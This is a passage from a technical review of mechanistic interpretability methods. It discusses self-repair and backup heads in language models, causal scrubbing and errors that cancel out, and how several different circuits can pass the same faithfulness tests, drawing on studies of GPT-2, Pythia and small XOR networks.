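The backups seem to respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the team picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal does. Removing these sets instead of the name movers did not expose the backups. The ranking's score fell from 0.94 to 0.40, where 0.5 is chance. The published list of backups may be incomplete, though, because freezing the eight highest-scoring heads caused a loss of 0.90, more than freezing the eight documented backups did. The evidence is weaker for other groups of heads. The score agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

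### The Hydra effect and self-repair

Compensation also occurs in models other than GPT-2 small. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let everything after it recompute.

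For most layers and prompts, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation also deprives later layers of their input. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Some late MLPs also pushed the top answer down less than they had before the ablation. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, the changes in attention and MLPs together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

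The Hydra effect is named after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off, but the name fits only part of the result. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in how later layers changed. Almost all of that came from MLPs suppressing the model's answer less, and very little from another attention layer taking over.

The difference between cancellation and compensation matters for a claim about mechanism. Suppose a layer contributes $x$, and a later component always cancels it by contributing $-x$. Ablating the layer sets both contributions to 0, so the total is 0 before and after. Now suppose the later component contributes nothing while the layer is intact, and $x$ when the layer is ablated. The total is $x$ before and after. Neither ablation changes the output, but the layer's contribution reaches the output only in the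 second network, where the later component replaces it after the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary training text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head was adding 0.5 to the correct logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

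"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" resampled each attention head of Pythia-1B in turn, replacing its output with its output on other text, over a million tokens. In this model and several others, the rest of the network made up for part of the loss of many later-layer heads, on average, on the tokens where those heads had the largest direct effect. The amount of repair varied widely between tokens. For a single head, it could be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's original effect on another, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

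Partial repair is less of a problem than complete repair for someone looking for a circuit. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate of their importance will rarely exclude them from the circuit. Borderline components are more likely to be missed, especially if the amount of repair differs between them.

### Does anything take over?

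Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for compensation. They conjecture that training sometimes breaks components, which would favor networks that still work when a component fails, but they have no direct evidence for this.

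Some self-repair occurs even if no other component responds. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream makes the stream smaller, so layer normalisation leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose the correct logit is 15 and the head supplies 0.5 of it. If removing the head scales up the remaining 14.5 by 2%, the new logit is 14.79, a loss of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure only a rough guide. Rescaling doesn't explain the backups in the name circuit, however. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* held the scaling fixed, the backups stood out more clearly from other heads.

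Another source of compensation is what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. If one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the first removes both contributions, and the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the neuron that compensated most for the loss of one particular head offset at least 10% of that head's effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible vary from prompt to prompt.

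A more speculative idea is that the model makes successive attempts at the same answer. An early component writes a signal that some task needs doing, the first capable head does it, and later heads act only if the signal is still there. Rushing and Nanda offer some support, finding that the backup name movers move names in other kinds of text and start doing so when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But the model does not seem to compensate for the loss of previous-token and induction heads, so the idea applies to some heads at most.

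Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think that the whole picture of components stepping in is mistaken. They asked four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The team turned this signal down in steps instead of deleting it. At $\lambda = 1$ the neurons have their ordinary values, at $\lambda = 0$ they sit midway between their values for the true and false versions of the statement, and at $\lambda = -1$ they have the value from the opposite version. The contribution of a later component $r$ then followed a straight line:

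$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

For example, if $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -0.5$, the contribution is 0.5 in an ordinary run, 1 when the signal is removed, and 1.5 when it is reversed. A backup that switches on only after a failure would instead stay near 0.5 at first and then rise.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components and found that 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, which makes them "counterweights". Lines fitted at three settings also predicted the results at two settings in between. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that an ablation only removes what the counterweights were already opposing, and that the network doesn't react to the damage.

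Their analysis also shows that "removal" can be a poor description of ablation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 for true statements and 4 for false ones, so 3 is neutral. Setting it to zero pushes it three times as far from neutral in the "true" direction as any true statement does, rather than removing the distinction.

The straight line is good evidence against a sudden switch in these components, but weaker evidence that all self-repair works this way, because the experiments on the four larger models cover one task and the team chose components that write words related to truth or falsity. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that self-repair is more varied. Removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one by one strengthened the backup response and reduced the suppression from other heads almost to zero. Blocking only the direct path from the removed heads to the backups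 produced almost no backup response, so in that model the backups do not simply react to the missing output.

Layers also often oppose each other in ordinary runs, when nothing has been ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous one wrote, and the average cosine similarity between their contributions is about −0.2. If the two vectors are equally long, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. The correction is larger when the earlier contribution is larger, so ablating a layer should also remove some of the opposition to it. This can't explain the backups in the name circuit, because that circuit is in GPT-2, one of the two families without the pattern.

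A description of how the intact model picks "Mary" can leave out a dormant backup head and still be correct, because that head does nothing until another fails. But a counterweight acts on every run, so a circuit that omits it is wrong about ordinary runs even if it has an excellent score.

### Causes that ablation misses

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects these findings to an old problem in the philosophy of causation. Most experiments on networks treat A as a cause of B if B would not have happened without A. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at once. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so by this standard neither caused it to break. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, they call it preemption. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption.

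He writes that ordinary ablation finds the primary cause in such cases and misses only the backup. That holds for GPT-2 small because the backups are imperfect, so ablation still removes 11% of the logit difference. With a perfect backup, ablating either component alone would change nothing, and the experimenter would miss both.

Ablation can also miss causes further upstream. A component can strongly affect a second one that strongly affects the output, while ablating the first barely changes the output. Similarly, when a hiker survives by ducking a rolling boulder, the boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Mueller found an example in a circuit that Pythia-70M uses to continue numbered lists. The published circuit contained a feature that promotes the next number, with nothing feeding into it. When he measured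 effects on that feature instead of on the output, he found earlier features that detect single numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences.

Testing every combination of components would catch all redundant causes, but GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs alone, and there are far too many larger sets to test. Preemption is easier to handle because one can ablate the causes already found and search again, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* does. To detect overdetermination, Mueller recommends ablating components where they are active, activating them on inputs where they are normally inactive, and searching greedily over sets of components. He also notes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Causes usually add up, so each has some measurable effect.

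### Causal scrubbing

The second problem, cancelling errors, is easiest to see in a test of whole hypotheses. In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), every hypothesis implies a set of activation swaps that should not affect the network's performance. For example, if a component only represents whether a number is above 3, its activations on any two inputs where that number is above 3 should be interchangeable. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps the hypothesis allows at once and checks whether the network still performs as well.

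Suppose the input is three numbers. The hypothesis says that component A checks whether the first is above 3, B checks whether the second is, and D reports whether at least one of them is. A third component, C, supposedly doesn't matter. The test then runs as follows:

1. Pick a reference input, say (5, 6, 7). D should be "yes".
2. Pick a random input on which D should also be "yes", say (8, 0, 4). Here A should be "yes" and B "no".
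3. For A, pick a random input whose first number is above 3, such as (6, 1, 9), and compute A's activation from that number. The other two numbers supposedly don't matter to A, so take them from yet another input.
4. For B, do the same with an input whose second number is 3 or less, such as (2, 3, 5).
5. For C, use its activation on any input at all.
6. Compute D from these three activations, let it produce the network's output, and score that output against the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).

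Repeating this over many reference inputs gives an average loss. Redwood Research converts this average to a percentage, where 100% is the untouched network's loss and 0% is the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers.

Suppose a small program adds four random digits from left to right, ((first + second) + third) + fourth, but someone believes that it adds the fourth digit before the third. On 4, 9, 6, 1, the right answer is 20. If the hypothesis were true, the sum before the last step would be 4 + 9 + 1 = 14, so the test may replace that sum with the one from 5, 8, 3, 1, where the first, second and fourth digits also add up to 14. But the program's actual sum at that point is 5 + 8 + 3 = 16. Under the hypothesis, the last digit added is the third, 6, so the test may replace it with the last digit added on 2, 0, 6, 7, which also has 6 in third place. The program actually adds 7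 last on that input. The output is therefore 16 + 7 = 23 instead of 20, which shows that the hypothesis is wrong.

This hypothesis gives an average squared error of 33. The true order gives 0. Swapping only the first two digits also gives 0, since their sum is the same either way. Reversing the entire order gives 66, no better than shuffling the answers. In this program, causal scrubbing ranks the hypotheses sensibly.

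Real explanations did less well. Redwood Research tested three claims about a small transformer that decides whether brackets balance. Combining the broadest claim with either of the two more detailed ones recovered 88% or 84% of the performance, and combining all three recovered 72%. A simple account of induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" predicts "B" after the next "A", recovered 35% in a two-layer model. Several additions to the hypothesis raised this to 86%. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote that causal scrubbing had helped convince the team to stop working on such explanations.

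### Errors that average out

A false hypothesis can still get a high score. Suppose one part of a network outputs $a + p$ and another outputs $b - p$, where $p$ is a bit that both parts can read. The network adds the two outputs, so $p$ cancels and the answer is always $a + b$, as it would be if the parts held only $a$ and $b$. Under that hypothesis, replacing the first part's output with its output from another run with the same $a$ would not change the answer. The replacement actually changes the sum to $a + b + (p' - p)$, where $p'$ is the other run's bit.

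| $p$ in this run | $p'$ in the other run | First part after the swap | Second part | Error in the sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | $a$ | $b$ | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | $a + 1$ | $b$ | +1 |
| 1 | 0 | $a$ | $b - 1$ | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | $a + 1$ | $b - 1$ | 0 |

If both bits are fair and independent, the four rows are equally likely. The average error is 0, but the average absolute error is ½. Someone who reported only the average output, such as an average logit difference, would see no change and miss that the two parts coordinate.

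Swapping both parts together also hides the problem, because $p'$ then cancels just as $p$ did. Joint ablation exposes backups, but the shared bit here shows up when the parts are swapped separately.

Taking absolute errors is enough in this example because the network was always right to begin with. When the network makes mistakes of its own, a swap can correct some of them. Suppose a network should add up a list of digits that ends in +1 or −1, with equal probability, but its answer is always 2 too high. Someone claims that it ignores the last number. This is false, since the network does add it. To test the claim, we replace the last number with one from a random list:

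- Half the time the number stays the same, and the answer is still 2 too high.
- A quarter of the time −1 becomes +1, and the answer is 4 too high.
- A quarter of the time +1 becomes −1, and the answer is exactly right.

The average absolute error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance. Less accurate networks leave more room for this.

Redwood Research describes two more ways a false or incomplete hypothesis can score too well. First, it can leave out components that restrain a useful shortcut, such as the negative name movers, and the performance gained can make up for whatever else the hypothesis is missing. The second way is the reverse of the example with $p$. Suppose two parts both contain the same error, +1 or −1, so that the total is always off by 2 and the squared error is 4. If the hypothesis overlooks this connection and the test swaps the parts separately,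 the errors cancel half the time and the average squared error drops to 2, which makes the network look better than it is.

### Average or per-input error?

One remedy is to compare the scrubbed output with the network's own output on each input before averaging. This would detect the effect of the last number in the list, because the swap changes the answer by an average of 1 in absolute value. It would also show how much the name circuit's scores vary between prompts.

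Shlegeris objects that this asks too much of an explanation. Sometimes we want to explain an average, such as a model's performance on a test set. Networks also contain interference, small errors that arise because unrelated features share neurons. An explanation that leaves out the interference will make wrong predictions on individual inputs, even if it captures everything that makes the model perform well.

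A third network, which outputs $a + b$ plus interference of +1 or −1, illustrates the objection. The hypothesis is only that the network adds $a$ and $b$, so the test takes the interference from another run.

| Network | Hypothesis | Average change in output | Average absolute error, before → after | Average absolute difference from the network's own output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $(a + p) + (b - p)$ | The parts hold $a$ and $b$ | 0 | 0 → 0.5 | 0.5 |
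| Sum that is 2 too high | It ignores the last number | 0 | 2 → 2 | 1 |
| $a + b$ with interference | It adds $a$ and $b$ | 0 | 1 → 1 | 1 |

The last two rows show the same pattern, although one hypothesis is false and the other is incomplete. Shlegeris is right that a per-input mismatch doesn't refute an explanation, but a matching average doesn't show that the explanation is correct either. The two cases differ in which inputs produce the errors. In the network that is 2 too high, the last number predicts the errors, because the output rises only on lists that end in −1 and falls only on lists that end in +1. If no feature of the input predicts the errors, it is more reasonable to call them noise, though nobody may have looked for the right feature yet.

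Redwood Research instead proposes letting an opponent add details to the hypothesis. If an added detail changes the score a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important. This works for $p$ if the score uses absolute errors, because requiring the swapped runs to share the same $p$ reduces the error from ½ to 0. It fails for the list, where requiring the same last number leaves the average error at 2. A stronger opponent could also choose the swaps. Picking the worst allowed swap for each list turns every −1 into +1 and leaves every +1 unchanged, which raises the average error to 3 and exposes the false claim. But the worst swap would also raise the error in the network with harmless interference whenever that interference is larger on some inputs than on others, so someone would still have to find out what caused a high worst-case error.

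## Different circuits that pass the same tests

Two quite different circuits in the same model can get equally excellent scores under fair conditions. The tests then haven't shown which of the two the model uses. The fourth premise excludes this case by requiring that no substantially different circuit or algorithm does equally well.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes an input X, which is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1, so the output always equals X.

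The possible circuits are {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty circuit. To measure faithfulness, we set everything outside the circuit to 0. For the circuit {A}, this sets B to 0, so the output equals A, which equals X. {A} is therefore perfectly faithful, and so are {B} and {A, B}. Only the empty circuit fails, because it outputs 0 even when X is 1.

Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that works. Here that preference rules out {A, B}, the only circuit that describes the whole network, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. No measure of simplicity or elegance that treats the two components alike can break the tie, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

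Interventions on single components do distinguish between circuits that pass the same tests. A circuit holds each component it leaves out at 0, so it predicts that intervening on that component will have no effect.

| Experiment | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X = 1, nothing changed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, nothing changed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1, A set to 0 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
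| X = 1, B set to 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| X = 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| X = 0, B set to 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |

The wrong predictions are in bold. Setting A to 0 is Wang and colleagues' completeness test with one component removed. Setting A to 1 is equivalent to patching in A's value from an input where X is 1. Only {A, B} gets every row right, so it is now identifiable, meaning it is the only candidate left after the tests.

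*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also proves that adding experiments never enlarges the set of candidates that fit perfectly. But most researchers use an average score with a pass mark, and then adding experiments can let more candidates pass. A circuit that gets 7 of 10 experiments right fails an 80% threshold, but if someone adds ten easy experiments and it gets them all right, it passes with 17 of 20.

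### Counting every candidate

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for different circuits that pass the same tests, using networks so small that they could list every circuit. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. When run alone, 85 of its circuits gave the right answer on every validation example.

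Méloux and colleagues then looked for logic gates that could describe each neuron in those circuits. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. With a cut-off at 0.3 the neuron is an OR gate, and with a cut-off at 0.7 it is an AND gate. The researchers accepted a set of gate labels for a circuit if the gates' values matched the activations at every step. The circuits had an average of 535.8 acceptable sets, or 45,543 in total.

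They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. Of 56 formulas for XOR, they tried two on this network:

- Check whether at least one input is 1 and whether they are not both 1, then require both conditions.
- Check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then accept either.

These formulas disagree about the intermediate steps. On the input (1, 0), both of the first formula's conditions hold, but only one of the second's does. Méloux and colleagues nevertheless found mappings for both with a perfect interchange intervention accuracy, 159 mappings in all. (Much depends on how freely one may translate activations into an algorithm's variables.)

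As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

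The totals overstate the number of substantially different explanations. They include near-duplicates, because adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit, just as both {A} and {A, B} pass in the first example. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so there are few cases in which a wrong explanation could fail. But the two formulas are not near-duplicates, and a perfect score did not distinguish between them.

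### Two circuits for the name task

Nobody can list every circuit in GPT-2 small, but it is possible to find one circuit and then search for another that differs from it. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this with a method that learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. It favours small circuits that can do the task alone and whose removal stops the model from doing it. After finding one circuit, the team searched again with an added penalty:

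$$\text{penalty} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \cdots + p_n}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of edges in the model, $n$ is the number in the first circuit, and $p_i$, which lies between 0 and 1, is higher when the new search is more likely to keep the first circuit's $i$-th edge. The second circuit therefore scores worse if it reuses edges from the first.

On the name task, the team found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each preferred the right name on every test sentence with all other edges set to zero. They shared 96 edges, which is 4.1% of the 2,351 that appear in at least one of them. Other tasks gave similar results:

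| Task | Accuracy of the two circuits | Shared edges | Shared edges without the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% |
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 96.8%, 92.6% | 5.1% | 26.4% |
| Python documentation | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% |

In 20 runs on the name task with the penalty, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy and had just 11 edges in common.

The two circuits share 96 edges despite the penalty, while two random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46, although Chen, Jin and colleagues describe the overlap between pairs as close to chance. Twenty random circuits would almost never have even one edge common to all of them, so the 11 edges common to all twenty circuits here are evidence of a shared core. The two circuits differ more in their connections than in their components. Each uses around 70% of the model's components, and 64% of the components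 that appear in either circuit appear in both, compared with about 54% by chance.

Accuracy is also a lenient measure, because a circuit that puts "Mary" ahead by 0.1 logits scores the same as one that puts it ahead by 3.5. In another experiment, the team used a different search method and replaced activations with values from corrupted prompts. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their edges when circuits only had to favour the right name, and 34.0% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. This suggests that many of the alternative circuits match the model on the one comparison the task measures but on little else.

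### A circuit with three edges

The 11 common edges alone do the name task with over 90% accuracy. Chen, Jin and colleagues found that three of them together reach 86.7%. These three form a chain from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output.

This route is surprising because head 10.7 is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, which normally attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. In the three-edge circuit, however, nothing feeds the head's queries and keys, so it should spread its attention evenly over all the words so far. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the logit for "John" more and leave "Mary" ahead. If this is right, the three-edge circuit gets its high score by counting names, a process that exists only because of the ablation, and it uses a head that does nearly the opposite in the intact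 model.

The team wanted to know whether any of the three edges is indispensable. Removing any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The second result is hard to understand, because once the edge from head 10.7 to the output is removed, removing one of that head's inputs can affect the output only through the few components after the head.

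When the search had to avoid all three edges, it found no circuit with over 80% accuracy on the full task. It did find accurate circuits for each order of the names separately, and Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that no edge is essential. But if the names always come in the same order, the right answer is always in the same place, so a circuit could copy the name in that position without checking which name repeats. Success on this easier task therefore doesn't show that a circuit can do the full task without the three edges.

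### AND, OR and adding

Whether two circuits are competing explanations depends partly on how their components combine. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways in which several inputs can affect a later component. All of them may be needed (AND), any one may be enough (OR), or each may add its own contribution (ADDER). Heimersheim and Nanda had already used logic gates to show that breaking and restoring identify different components, and Chen, Zhu and colleagues use this difference to sort edges into these three types.

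| Type | Breaking one input in a clean run | Restoring one input in a corrupted run | Which search finds the edge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND | Large effect | Little effect | Breaking only |
| OR | Little effect | Large effect | Restoring only |
| ADDER | Partial effect | Partial effect | Both |

They ran both searches on the name task in GPT-2 small and checked the sorting by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing one AND edge did most of the damage, so removing a second made little further difference. Removing a single OR edge had very little effect. Removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one.

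The smallest faithful circuit must include every AND edge and every ADDER edge, but only one edge from each OR. A model with ten ORs of two edges each therefore has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ equally small and equally faithful circuits. In GPT-2 small, the OR edges into a component came almost exclusively from heads that have the same function in Wang and colleagues' circuit, while AND edges typically came from heads with different functions. Many of the 1,024 circuits would therefore describe the same procedure and differ only in which heads carry it out, a much smaller difference than the one between the two formulas for XOR.

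Combining the two searches should make the results more consistent, because the search no longer has to pick one edge from each OR arbitrarily. Chen, Zhu and colleagues generated 30 circuits of each kind and counted the edges that differed between pairs. For circuits of 1,000 edges on the name task, the combined search lowered the average difference by about 22 edges with ACDC and 90 with a gradient-based method. We can't tell from these reductions how much the circuits still differed.

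The sorting can also mislabel ADDER edges as AND edges. If the breaking search returns more edges than the restoring search, some ADDER edges will appear only in the breaking search's results, as AND edges do. The team therefore keeps the two circuits about equal in size. The method also can't recognise more complicated combinations, such as XOR.

### Neurons that can each flip an answer

When a test has a threshold, effects that add together can look like rival mechanisms. In the second study of his paper on neuron groups, Yavuz asked three small language models questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the values they take on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In 28 of 32 cases,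 the model then preferred the intermediate answer. Doing the same with 12 random neurons never had this effect.

Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of twelve neurons. The full group was rarely necessary, and often two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer.

| Model | Answers flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips the answer | Flipped answers with two separate flipping subsets |
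| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by 4 or more. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data and calls the analysis exploratory.

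We would expect this link with confidence if the neurons' effects add up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead of "Scar" by 1 logit. If the lead is 4, any five neurons are enough to flip the answer, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If the lead is 8, it takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, so the number of separate sets reflects the distance to the threshold more than the mechanism. In Yavuz's data, adding up the neurons' individual effects accounted for 84–90% of the variance in the subsets' effects, so additive effects describe the group better than several independent mechanisms do.

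When Yavuz rephrased a question, the same neurons mattered, and the ranking of subsets by their effect hardly changed (correlation 0.97–0.98). But intervening on them lowered the lead by only 9–18% on other two-step questions, compared with 152–189% on the original question, so we can learn little from them about how the models handle two-step questions in general. Their effect also doesn't come entirely from supplying "Simba", because giving them values from an unrelated two-step question still lowered the lead by 85–92%.

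### Does the model have several mechanisms?

Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that the rival circuits are real and that GPT-2 has many mechanisms for picking the name. They say these mechanisms are "already present and active" in ordinary runs, unlike backup heads, which take over after a failure. That would be correct for the A-or-B network, since both pathways carry X every time.

Their own removal test suggests that GPT-2 doesn't have two independent mechanisms working side by side, as the A-or-B network does. If we remove A from that network, the output is still right because B still works. When the team removed the first of their two circuits from GPT-2, 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place, but the model picked the right name only 46.2% of the time, about the same as guessing. Removing the second circuit instead gave 45.8%. So each circuit can do the task when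 everything else is set to zero, but the edges it doesn't share with the other circuit can't do it when the edges outside both circuits are also running. Either both circuits depend on the 96 edges they share, or the edges outside them interfere.

The team also offers a theoretical argument for many mechanisms. If each edge adds its own contribution to the output, and there are vastly more sets of edges than distinguishable outputs, then some very different sets must have nearly the same total effect. This convincingly explains why searches keep finding new circuits. But the argument assumes that each circuit's output stays close to the full model's, so it doesn't prove that such circuits exist. It also gets weaker as the comparison covers more prompts and tokens, because the number of distinguishable outputs grows. Two sets of edges can also have the same total effect even if the model uses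 neither as a unit.

### Reporting a class of circuits

A more cautious response is to report every circuit that fits instead of picking one, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends. For the A-or-B network, a researcher who had tested only faithfulness would report that either pathway suffices. This limits the conclusions to what is true of all the candidate circuits.

Listing the circuits that pass the tests works less well for GPT-2. The 20 circuits for the name task together cover 7,382 edges, almost a quarter of the model's total, and further searches would probably add more. Which circuits pass also depends on the score used. Many that pass on accuracy would fail if they had to match all the model's probabilities. A list of circuits is useful mainly if someone can say what the circuits have in common.

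Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two explanations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To compare two models, they alter parts of the first that supposedly don't matter for the task, which gives a variant with the same mechanism, and check whether the variant's internal activations are closer to the original's than to the second model's. They do the same starting from the second model, and repeat the whole procedure. The score is near 1 if the variants are no closer to their own originals than to the other model, and 0 if they are always closer to their own originals.

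They tested this on six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Models with the same algorithm scored high. The four algorithms that sort the list first averaged 0.43 against one another and 0.01 against the other two, which look for duplicates by counting. On the name task, models averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 across the two families.

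Sun and Toneva's method is a promising way to compare models, but it can't show which of several rival circuits in one model is right. They make the variants by altering components outside a known circuit, so they must already have decided which circuit is right. Starting with a different circuit would give different variants, and possibly a different score.

### Same algorithm, different heads

Perhaps the circuits vary while the algorithm stays the same. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence for this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. On the name task, some heads lost their roles during training, but the model kept doing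 the task in the same way using other heads. Models of very different sizes also seemed to use similar algorithms.

This finding, like the OR edges, supports describing mechanisms by their roles. But Tigges and colleagues compared training stages and model sizes, and did not search for rival circuits within one model. They also scored the heads only for types found in earlier work, which would not reveal an unfamiliar algorithm. The three-edge circuit may use a different algorithm, which counts names instead of tracking the position of the repeated name.

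Comparing circuits at a coarser level can also make them look more similar than they are. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, July 2026) compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from one in which 75% of the weights were zero. Both models were trained to predict the next step of short formal proofs. For each circuit, Sheng and Fu listed the ten attention heads with the most connections. The lists overlapped by 0.666 on average, where 1 means identical, but most of this overlap came from how the program broke ties. Many heads had tied for a place, and the program chose among them in numerical order, so the same heads often got onto both lists. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028.

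Finer comparisons gave no better support. Groups of connections overlapped by 0.163, against 0.155 for a random baseline. These are two different models, so they could share an algorithm despite a low overlap, but the 0.666 isn't evidence that they do. Two extractions from the same model overlapped by 0.78–0.80, which is also hard to interpret because random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75–0.77. The training conditions that led to larger circuits under one version of the extraction also did so under another, but circuits of the same size can have nothing else in common. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report the extraction rule, how they handled ties, the random baseline and the level at which they compared the circuits.

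### Looking for experiments that separate the rivals

The remaining response is to run more experiments, which the evidence favours, at least as a way to reduce the number of candidate circuits. Single interventions settled the A-or-B case, circuits were more alike when they had to match all the model's probabilities, and combining the two kinds of search made the results less arbitrary.

It is unclear how far it can go. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that we knew in advance which interventions would separate A from B. Finding those interventions is an unsolved problem in a large network, where two pathways may be redundant on some prompts and not on others. Running more experiments of the same kind may not help much, since each of Chen, Jin and colleagues' two circuits would presumably still choose the right name on thousands more sentences from the same templates.

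A more efficient test would be to find an input on which the rival circuits give different outputs and run the intact model on it. For example, a sentence could mention "Mary" and "John" twice each before the blank. If the three-edge circuit works by counting names, it should not clearly favor either one, while a circuit that tracks who is giving the drink might still output "Mary". The intact model's answer would then be evidence against one of the circuits.

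## Whether matching outputs validates the internal steps

Méloux and colleagues fitted two formulas for XOR to the same small network, and both had perfect interchange intervention accuracy even though the formulas have different intermediate steps. This can happen because the experiments intervene inside the network but score only its output. The fifth premise also requires the internal steps to match, including the effects of one component on another.

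### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction is the most developed account of such a match. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats the network and the hypothesised algorithm as two causal models, each a set of variables with a rule for computing every variable from others. An alignment between the models assigns each variable of the algorithm a non-overlapping group of network components and a rule for translating the group's activations into a value of that variable. The description omits components that belong to no group.

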